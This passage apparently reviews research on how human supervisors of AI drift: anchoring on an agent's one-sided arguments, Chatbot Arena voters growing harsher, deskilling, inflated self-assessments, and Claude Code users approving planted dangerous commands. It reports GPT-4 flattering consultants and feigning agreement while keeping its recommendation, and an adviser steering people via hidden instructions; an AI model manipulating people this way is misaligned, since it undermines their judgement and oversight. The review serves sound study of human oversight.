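After the task, a questionnaire asked the analysts why they had chosen each option, without letting them look back at the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their answers, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as the others (71 versus 73 on a 100-point scale).

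The answers don't quite show that the experts followed the agent without noticing, as press reports concluded. The questionnaire asked for reasons, and someone who finds an argument convincing will naturally repeat it without saying where it came from. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along with the agent. The ratings of ownership are also hard to interpret, because they concerned the final recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was weakest.

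Still, a manager who read only these answers would have had little chance of discovering how much the agent had contributed. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI reveals only part of its influence.

In an experiment published in 1987, Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents and students to value property, and varied the listed price they saw. The estate agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience, but the listed price moved their valuations as much as the students', as Requarth recounts. The students admitted that the price had influenced them. The estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. Their denial is better evidence that professionals misjudge what influenced them than the analysts' silence, because the estate agents were commenting on the influence itself.

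In a real market, a listed price carries some information about a house, so it's reasonable to consider it. But irrelevant numbers can also influence professionals. Requarth cites German legal professionals whose sentencing decisions varied with the roll of loaded dice.

### Two accounts of anchoring

Psychologists have two main explanations for these results. The first is insufficient adjustment. People start from the number in front of them and adjust it until it seems plausible, so they stop at the near edge of the plausible range. If an estate agent thinks a house could be worth anything from £190,000 to £220,000, they would value it at £220,000 if the listed price were £240,000, and at £190,000 if it were £170,000.

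The second is selective recall, which Strack and Mussweiler developed in the 1990s. In this account, a person first considers whether the number could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it, and then bases the estimate on those facts. A high listed price brings to mind the new kitchen, while a low one brings to mind the noise from the road. In one of their experiments, people recognised summer-related words more easily after considering whether Germany's average annual temperature was above or below 20°C, and winter-related words more easily after considering 5°C.

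Selective recall seems to explain the estate agents' denials better. The kitchen is real, and they did think about it, so they could honestly say they relied on the features of the house. They didn't know why the kitchen had come to mind before the road.

It also fits the farm trial better, since a choice between two statistical methods offers no scale along which to adjust. However, the analysts hardly needed to recall supporting reasons, because the agent supplied them, and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. This may be closer to one-sided persuasion than to anchoring. The trial can't separate the two, because the agent always gave arguments for its position. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a conversation changed far more answers than a bare statement of the AI's choice did, which suggests that the arguments caused much of the change. A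 translation draft usually comes without arguments, so it could influence the translator less than the agent influenced the analysts.

### The same grade under a different label

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos got a different result from the earlier experiments, which suggest that people yield to a machine's proposal. In their *PNAS Nexus* experiment, which Parker (2026) describes in *Humans Monitoring AI*, education experts reviewed suggested grades for the same student work. The researchers told one group that an AI had suggested the grades and the other that a human grader had.

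When a suggested grade was harsher than the experts would have given, they raised it more if they believed it came from an AI. Parker reports that the resulting gap was 22% larger under the AI label. If the gap is the size of the upward correction, experts who raised harsh grades labelled as human by 5 points on average would have raised those labelled as AI by about 6. Parker's explanation is that experts respect a colleague's severity but feel freer to overrule a machine.

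Automation bias would have produced the opposite result. The grading result suggests that the translator might be more lenient with a new colleague's draft than with the model's, but it does not show that she would review the model's work better. An essay has no true grade, so neither group of reviewers was wrong, yet students would receive different marks for the same work because of a label.

This result is compatible with the farm trial. Goulas and colleagues changed the label but not the grades, whereas Herdağdelen and colleagues changed the proposal, which every participant knew came from an AI. A reviewer could trust an AI less than a colleague and still end up close to whatever it proposed. Because the farm trial had no group with a human adviser, it can't show whether a well-prepared colleague arguing for one option would have had more or less influence than the agent.

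### Consultants who challenged the model

A supervisor who is suspicious of a proposal can ask the model to justify it. "GenAI as a Power Persuader", summarised in Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, examines what happens next. In the study, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to compare a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts the employees sent, about 60 per person.

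GPT-4 tended to defend its recommendation more strongly as the consultants challenged it. It first added statistics and other information that supported its original conclusion. When they pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept the conclusion. If they continued, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them.

This seems to conflict with the finding that models often abandon correct answers under pressure. Part of the explanation may be that the consultants often asked for clarification or justification instead of asserting a different answer, a distinction that also mattered in Huang and Zhang's tests. GPT-4 could also agree superficially, telling a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" while still recommending the same brand.

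The logs show what GPT-4 wrote, but they are weaker evidence of how it affected the consultants' judgement, because the study did not randomly assign some of them a model that conceded when challenged. A forceful defence is also appropriate if the recommendation is good. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may respond differently. But with any model, if a challenge produces six more reasons for the same brand and none for its rivals, the consultant has learned little about whether the brand is the best choice. If the selective recall explanation is right, the consultant will also find it harder to think of reasons against the brand.

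### Whether following a defensible proposal is a failure

One could object that none of this is a failure. The agent in the farm trial was honest, and both options were defensible. 新智元 also reports serious flaws in 3 of the 50 analyses done with the agent and 6 of the 11 done without it, with median times of 65 and 90 minutes respectively. The 11 people who worked without AI had chosen to do so, and they may have differed in other ways. Still, someone with no view on how to weight farms would seem to lose little by taking the agent's suggestion.

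Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, was not surprised by the farm trial, because researchers' free choices have long influenced their studies' results. Lasser also calls the task relatively low-stakes and value-neutral, and suggests that people are easier to influence on tasks that matter less to them. The trial did not vary the stakes, so it can't test this.

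The objection is largely right for a single analyst, but weaker when an organisation relies on several. Suppose the cooperative hires two analysts to check each other, and each would be equally likely to choose either option without an agent. They would agree on any one choice half the time, and on all four choices once in 16. If they use agents that favour the same options, and each follows the agent 86% of the time, they would agree on any one choice about 76% of the time and on all four about a third of the time. The board would probably take their agreement as confirmation, although the second analysis added less independent evidence than it seemed to. Real analysts share training and conventions, so they would agree on a choice more than half the time even without agents.

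Agents tend to favour the same options. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned positions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a false consensus among teams that share a model, which could also make reviews of AI safety less independent. A shared preference would push many analyses in the same direction, whereas random preferences would roughly cancel out. A company could also choose the direction deliberately. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which most people still called an adviser helpful after it had followed hidden instructions to promote a worse option.

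If the analyst's report doesn't mention the choice between counting every farm equally and giving large farms more weight, the board also loses the chance to decide. The members might want to make that choice themselves, because it depends partly on whose gains matter. An analyst who writes "I weighted by production because it reflects the cooperative's total output" gives a sound reason, but the board will assume the analyst considered both options, when the analyst may have seen a case for only one.

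## Studies over time: how the supervisor's standard moves

In March, the translator corrected "it is recommended that fluids be consumed", but in September she left it in. Her standard seems to have slipped, though she was reading different leaflets in September and the impersonal phrasing may have suited them better. To find out whether her standard has changed, the hospital would have to give her one of the March drafts again, preferably without her recognising it.

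If she then accepted a phrase she had once corrected, there could be three reasons. Her acceptance threshold may be lower, so she notices the phrase but thinks it is good enough. She may be reading less closely and miss it. Or she may have lost some of her skill and be unable to tell plain Polish from official Polish, however carefully she reads. Showing her both versions side by side would help to distinguish between them. If she prefers the plain one but would accept the other, her threshold has moved. If she says she would have changed the official one had she noticed it, she has been reading less closely. If she can't tell which is plainer, she has lost skill.

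### The same models over fifteen months

People who use a chatbot for a while often complain that it has got worse. The complaint may be right, because companies do change their models. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether the users might have changed instead. They used public records from Chatbot Arena, where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes that one is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

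Some models on the site never changed, because the company behind each one had either promised not to alter that dated version or released the finished model for anyone to download. Chen and colleagues analysed the 1,260,967 votes on pairs of these models from May 2023 to August 2024.

Their voting rule gives each voter a threshold. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and *r* is the lowest quality the voter will accept, the voter chooses "both are bad" when

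max(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *r*.

Suppose a voter would rate the two answers 6 and 7 out of 10 and accepts anything rated 5 or higher. She votes for the second answer. If her threshold rises to 8, she rejects both, though she would still prefer the second if she had to choose. She would also reject both if her threshold stayed at 5 but she read more closely, found invented dates in each answer and lowered her ratings to 3 and 4.

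The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair of models it rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, the summer and autumn of 2023 and February to August 2024. Between those periods, the share rose for all fourteen pairs, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The voters did not become worse at telling the answers apart, at least in 2024, the year with 92% of all the votes. When they picked a winner, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend, while "both are bad" rose by 1.91 points a month. If they had lost skill or stopped reading, their choices would have become more random and the stronger model's share would have moved towards a half. That share did fall in the first months after May 2023, but those months had few votes and a small set of early models.

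### Whether the prompts or the website changed

Harder prompts, companies running the same model with different settings, or a redesigned voting page could also have increased rejections. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on votes that these changes should have affected less, then compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
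|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Easy English prompts with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Pairs whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Only within the periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Voters' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

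Answer length is a useful check on settings because a new hidden instruction or limit would usually change how much a model writes. The voting page changed 56 times in the period, so some intervals between changes lasted only a few days, but the share rose within them too.

The possibility that prompts became harder is the most difficult explanation to rule out, because the public log contains no text. The log does label each prompt's language and difficulty, and whether it involves code or mathematics. Adjusting for these labels and for conversation length lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. People might still have asked harder questions in ways the labels miss. Chen and colleagues calculated that, for the trend to disappear, recorded and unrecorded features together would have to explain about twelve times as much of the variation in votes as the recorded ones do alone,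 assuming both kinds changed in a similar way.

The rise within the same voter matters most for supervisors. The site's average would also have become harsher if early users had been enthusiasts and later ones sceptics, even if nobody had changed their mind. The log identifies voters by network address, so two people sharing a connection may sometimes count as one voter, but this is unlikely to produce a steady trend across 24,508 addresses.

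### A reference point that follows experience

The psychologist Harry Helson offered an explanation for such changes in a 1964 book. In his adaptation-level theory, people judge each thing against a reference that combines all their experience of that kind of thing. As they see better examples, the reference rises, and something that has stayed the same seems worse.

If the reference were a simple average, a voter who had read 100 answers with an average quality of 60 would find an answer of 65 fairly good. After a long run of answers at 75, the voter would find the same answer disappointing. A single excellent answer would make little difference, since adding a 90 to the first 100 answers raises the average only to 60.3. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues also found that voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, although the site chose the models, so voters had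 not sought out strong ones themselves.

The theory also fits the newcomers. The later they joined, the harsher they were from their first recorded vote. They had presumably used better AI elsewhere, although they may also have been different kinds of people. Across the whole site, voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The models improved over that period, and a typical one from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the first.

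Chen and colleagues did not measure which other AI systems each voter had used. The models on the site improved at a nearly constant rate, so the data can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over the same months. Voters may have come to expect more, or they may have read more closely after learning where chatbots tend to go wrong, and the votes don't show which. People with at least ten earlier votes were about 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month, which fits either explanation.

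### Separating the judges from the work

A company that had watched only its own model's results on Arena would have wrongly concluded that the model was getting worse. Of the 18 unchanged models with the most votes over at least four months, 17 appeared to get significantly worse. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues used the pairs that did not include a given model to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted that amount from the rise in rejections of that model's pairs. If rejections of one model's pairs rose from 15% to 23%, for example, while rejections of all other unchanged pairs rose by 7 points, only 1 point might be due to the model itself. The correction reduced the average rise for the 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

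This works because the voters changed together. Supervisors can also differ from one another at any given time, and people who mark exams have long used statistical models to estimate how severe each marker is. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one of them, the many-facet Rasch model, to people who rate AI output. In this model, the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives a score of *k* instead of *k* − 1 is

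*θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*.

Here *θ* is the quality of the output, *δ* is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and *ρ* is the rater's severity. The last term, *τ*, has a separate value for each step on each rater's scale, which accounts for raters who avoid very high or very low scores.

Suppose the only scores are pass and fail, and *θ* − *δ* − *τ* is 1 for a leaflet. A rater with a severity of 0 would pass it 73% of the time, and one with a severity of 1 half the time. The model can estimate the difference in severity because the two raters have judged some of the same leaflets, or because a third rater has judged some of the leaflets that each of them judged. If nothing linked their work, a harsh rater with good leaflets would look the same as a lenient rater with bad ones.

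Raters' severity can change which system seems best. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed scores that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries. T5 had the highest average score of the AI systems. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the raters, two systems trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. Harsh raters had scored one of these two systems. The new ranking is tentative because the researchers had to fit their statistical model to each system separately, and they call the work a proof of concept.

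Their version gives each rater a fixed severity for each system, so it can't show a standard changing over time. One could adapt it by treating the translator in March and in September as two raters, provided she had judged some of the same passages in both months. Comparing her only with her colleagues would not reveal whether the whole team had become more lenient together, because their severities relative to one another would be unchanged.

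### Researchers who rated the same idea twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-written ideas and one idea from a published paper in the participant's field. The idea from the paper was the same both times, but nobody had told the participants that it would return.

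Between the rounds, the experimenters used the first ratings to tune the part of the system that selected the ideas. The second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but ratings of the repeated idea, which was identical in both rounds, rose by 0.44 points. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea from their change on the AI ideas, the improvement disappeared, leaving a difference of −0.16.

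A hospital could make the same mistake by adjusting the model's instructions to suit the translator's corrections in March and then taking her higher approval rate in April as evidence that the adjustment worked.

The data are too uncertain to establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that tuning brought only a passing gain. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected difference runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both zero and the full 0.29. The rise in the repeated idea's score could also be chance, since its interval, from −0.12 to 1.01, includes zero. On average, nearly three of the six AI ideas were the same in both rounds, which left little room for improvement.

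The study gives better evidence that individual ratings are unstable. The researchers estimate that one person's score for an idea would have to change by about 4.4 points out of ten before anyone could be confident it was more than noise. A hospital that asked its translator to judge a single old passage again would therefore learn almost nothing about whether her standard had shifted.

### Criteria that form during the work

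Supervisors may also change what they look for. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners building automatic checks for language-model output. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add new criteria and reinterpret the old ones. The researchers called this "criteria drift". They described the process but did not measure how far anyone's judgements moved.

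The Duke experiment from the following year allows a partial test. Participants gave each idea an overall score and also scored it on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each quality counted towards the overall score and found no significant change in these weights between rounds. But the participants were given the eight criteria and could not add others. The translator can add criteria as she works. She might never have thought about impersonal phrasing until the model used it, and she could reasonably start correcting it in April after accepting it in March, which would make her decisions inconsistent but improve her standard.

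### When errors become rare

As a model improves, its supervisor also sees errors less often. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which people sorted things into categories while the researchers made one category rarer. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they objected to innocuous ones. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect and paid them to resist it.

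If the translator's standard for "error" shifts the way people's standard for "blue" did, she is likely to become stricter as the drafts improve and start to correct phrases she would once have left alone. Her correction count would then understate the model's progress.

Research on searching points the other way. People miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans, when the targets are rare. In some experiments, making targets rarer raised the share missed from about 10% to between 30% and 40%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but they did not reliably get worse at telling targets from other things. Professionals shifted their standard about as much as novices did. Small studies tended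 to find larger effects, which suggests that researchers published striking results more readily and that the true average effect is smaller than the published average.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) studied both effects in one sorting task. As Caruso and colleagues report, people widened the rare category when nobody told them whether each answer was right, and narrowed it when they got this feedback. A likely reason is that feedback keeps confirming that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing. In searches, too, the shift towards missing rare targets was larger with feedback after every answer. Without feedback, the shift has sometimes disappeared, but searchers have not reliably become stricter. For example, neither experts nor novices shifted significantly when they looked for cancerous blood cells without feedback (*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification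 of blast cells*, 2025).

The translator seldom hears whether she was right, so her situation resembles the conditions without feedback. She is sorting when she decides whether a phrase sounds too official, and searching when she looks for the one wrong dose in a hundred fluent sentences. She might therefore become fussier about style without catching any more of the rare factual errors. This is only an analogy, since the experiments used dots and blood cells rather than prose. They also don't settle how long she would keep looking before deciding that a page had no errors.

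### Learning a machine's bias

In the studies so far, standards moved because the quality or the number of errors changed. Supervisors may also pick up the model's own biases. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these answers then answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

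A new group of 50 people judged 300 sets with this program. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the program's answer and could then change theirs. The share of "more sad" among their initial answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. The faces had not become sadder, so the participants had learned the program's bias and were applying it themselves before they saw its answer.

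If the translator made up her mind before looking at the draft, she would not anchor on a particular Polish sentence, but her standard could still shift. By September she might write "it is recommended that fluids be consumed" even without a draft in front of her.

People who saw other people's answers instead of the program's did not become more biased, partly because those answers were less biased to begin with. The label also mattered, because participants' bias grew less when the researchers presented the program as a person.

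The program exaggerated the original bias partly because the first group's answers were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot found that it reproduced a slight bias towards "more sad" almost exactly when the training answers were otherwise correct, but labelled every set "more sad" when the answers were random with the same bias. By analogy, a supervisor who corrects a phrase on some days and not on others may make a training algorithm more likely to exaggerate a slight preference.

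In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving right. They saw a program's estimate only after committing to their own. A program that overestimated by about 25 points gradually made people's estimates too high, and a separate group that worked only with this program ended up about 5 points too high on average. An accurate program made people more accurate. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally.

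The experiments tested quick judgements about unfamiliar images, while the translator has years of practice that might keep her standard from shifting. They also don't show how long the learned bias lasts after people stop using the program.

### Endoscopists after they had used AI

The best-known evidence that working with AI might change people's skill, as distinct from their standard, comes from a study of Polish endoscopists. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies in four centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen, but counted only those done without the software. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

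The doctors may have lost some of their ability to spot growths, or they may have been looking less carefully. They had not simply changed their minds about what counts as an adenoma, because pathologists identify adenomas under a microscope. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", according to HMP Global Learning Network. The study had no comparison group, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

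Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The seven less experienced doctors did better with the software, but after it was removed they showed no significant gain or loss when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

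The studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. If it does, a habit of looking less carefully would explain it better than a loss of ability. Their trial could also have missed a moderate decline, since the statistical uncertainty for the experienced doctors allows for a true fall from 28% to about 23%. The two studies also counted different kinds of growth.

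### Why voters grew harsher when supervisors may grow lax

The Arena voters became harder to please, although people usually worry that supervisors will become easier to please. Adaptation-level theory allows for either, depending on what people get used to. Arena voters saw many models, and the newer ones kept raising the average quality. The translator reads the same model's Polish every week, so its phrasing may gradually become her idea of how a leaflet sounds. If the hospital switched to a much better model, she might well become harsher about the old leaflets.

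Rejecting an answer is also easier for an Arena voter than for the translator. The voter can reject both answers with one click and then leave, while the translator has to rewrite whatever she rejects, usually before a deadline. The voter also sees two answers at once, so one may reveal something missing from the other, while the translator sees only one draft.

A harsher voter doesn't necessarily catch more errors, either. Nobody checked whether the answers rejected on Arena were in fact unacceptable, so the votes don't provide a catch rate. People may have rejected more answers for being bland or badly organised while missing as many false statements as before, a possibility Simon's model also left open.

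None of these studies followed people for months as they checked one model's work for errors the researchers already knew about. The Arena votes have no answer key, and the idea ratings cover about three weeks. The endoscopy studies lasted longer, but they counted what doctors found by themselves, not how many of the software's mistakes they noticed.

A direct test would need many passages. Suppose the translator's catch rate fell from 84% to 69%, as in the earlier example of a lowered threshold. By the usual calculation, a study would need about 120 known errors in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If 2% of passages contained an error, the study would need about 6,000 passages in March and another 6,000 in September.

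## Self-reports, usage records and incidents

Few hospitals could pay someone to find every error in 12,000 passages. It would be much cheaper to ask the translator how she checks her leaflets, look at her software's records, and wait for complaints. Researchers and journalists have gathered all three kinds of evidence about people who use AI in daily life and at work.

### What people say about checking

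Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 adults in the United States in May 2025. The sample matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check its output. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always", and 24% said they rarely or never check.

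Many people who checked AI output said they did so because they knew AI made mistakes or had seen it make one. One had received references to works that did not exist. Others checked because they were responsible for the result or did not want to look stupid in front of colleagues.

Those who did not check said they used AI only for unimportant things, they trusted it, or checking would defeat the purpose. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one wrote. Lijo's model supports this reasoning if the person has a good idea of how common errors are. Another respondent had checked at first but stopped once they trusted the answers. Stopping could also be sensible, but Lijo's example required 352 thorough checks that found no errors, and few people will have done anything like that many.

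In a quarter of the answers, people said they compared the output with other sources, mostly websites and search engines. A few people asked an expert or tried another AI tool. Using a second AI tool is a weaker check because different models often make the same mistakes. Some people looked at grammar and tone, which are weak evidence of accuracy.

In 11% of the answers, people said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that such people may skip the check when the only errors are hard to spot. If a draft contains ten errors and only three look odd, someone who looks up just the odd passages will miss the other seven. She may also come to trust her instincts too much, because she suspected every error she has found.

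The 75% figure probably overstates how often people check. Someone who said "yes" could be checking every answer or one a month. The question also came right after several others about AI's mistakes, which may have made people reluctant to admit that they don't check. Even an accurate figure would not show what share of errors they catch. The freelancers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues researched every answer for about 20 minutes and were still no more accurate than GPT-4.

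### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Testing a self-report requires a measurement to compare it with. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, made such a comparison for working speed in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

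The researchers estimated the effect of AI as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The developers forecast −24%. After the study they estimated −20%. The measured value was +19%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes and afterwards believed they had needed about 80, but the tools actually raised the time to 119. Experts in economics and machine learning did no better, forecasting savings of 39% and 38%.

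The developers had recorded their own task times, but they did each task only once and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. The coin flips made that comparison possible across many tasks. The translator has the same problem if she says that the model saves her two hours per leaflet. Her catch rate is even harder to judge, because she can time her work but has no similarly direct way to measure how many errors she misses.

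The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a new experiment that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the original study and 4% less for the new recruits. Both intervals include zero, but the true time savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. METR therefore considers the new figures only weak evidence about the size of the speedup, though it thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026.

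Other 2026 estimates are even higher. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and Kwa discloses that Claude, not a second person, checked the mathematics.

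Self-estimates are still hard to interpret. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the change in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

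Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect. METR leans towards the first explanation, but nobody timed their work. Telling a translator that supervisors overrate themselves could likewise lower her estimate of how many errors she catches without making it more accurate.

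### A better score and an inflated estimate

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) compared people's estimates with the quality of their answers instead of their speed. In the study, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. Afterwards they estimated how many they had got right.

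| | Questions right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI | 9.5 |
| Participants with ChatGPT | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone, average of 100 runs | 13.7 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score with ChatGPT | 16.5 |
| Participants' estimate of ChatGPT's score alone | 17.7 |

The participants probably did better than they would have without AI, although the comparison group came from an earlier study. But they did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, so on average their supervision added nothing. They still overestimated their score by about three and a half questions. The 22 best scorers got 16 right and thought they had got 17.7, while the 110 weakest averaged 10.8 and thought they had got 15.3.

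Much of participants' overestimate of their own scores may have come from overestimating ChatGPT's. They put its score four questions too high, a slightly larger error than they made about their own. Someone who accepts most of a model's answers, and thinks the model gets nearly 18 out of 20 right, will expect a high score. If this explains the overestimate, telling people the model's real error rate might correct much of it, but they still wouldn't know which of their answers were wrong.

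People who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. The study did not vary this knowledge, so it can't show that learning about AI causes overconfidence. But it gives employers little reason to assume that technically trained supervisors will know how well they are doing.

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes the published version of the research, two experiments with about 500 people. Participants overestimated their performance even though the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question. They often copied in the question and accepted the answer, which gave them few chances to notice errors.

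### What approval records show

Software records don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. The analysts in the farm trial rarely mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, but the transcripts recorded the agent's arguments. Companies that run AI agents also have records of millions of sessions, far more than any experiment could produce.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, such as changing a file or running a command. Users can switch on automatic approval and let it continue without asking. They can also interrupt it while it works. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people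 with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently. A beginner who approves each action before it runs can reject a bad one, and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. This plausibly explains why both figures rise together.

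More automatic approval could also reflect justified trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, people have less to correct. But users can also trust a tool without good reason, like the physicians who failed to notice that their heart-sound aid had stopped working.

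Alternatively, people may be checking less. Three developers could have identical records, with automatic approval in 40% of sessions and interruptions in 9% of turns, but supervise the agent differently. One has written automated tests that would catch most serious mistakes. Another reads every changed line after the agent finishes. The third turned off the approval prompts because they were annoying, and interrupts only when the agent is slow. The approval log doesn't show whether a developer reads the changes or how good the tests are, and an interruption doesn't show that anyone spotted an error. In Anthropic's sample, people interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Claude classified these cases, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations to check.

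The comparison by experience may also be biased, because people who distrusted Claude Code may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. Automatic approval could then appear to rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would remove this problem, but it would not show whether they caught the agent's errors.

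In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of requests for permission. This figure doesn't show which dangerous requests they missed. A developer who rejects 30 harmless requests out of 1,000 has an approval rate of about 97% whether or not she also rejects the single dangerous one.

Anthropic had to plant errors to find out what people were missing. It had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks, and replaced the text of one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, though part of this drop may be because people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer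 who could lose months of work. Anthropic was also arguing for adding an automatic check to its product, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that researchers chose to be obviously dangerous.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. They may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them, or plans may more often need changing. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to refine it.

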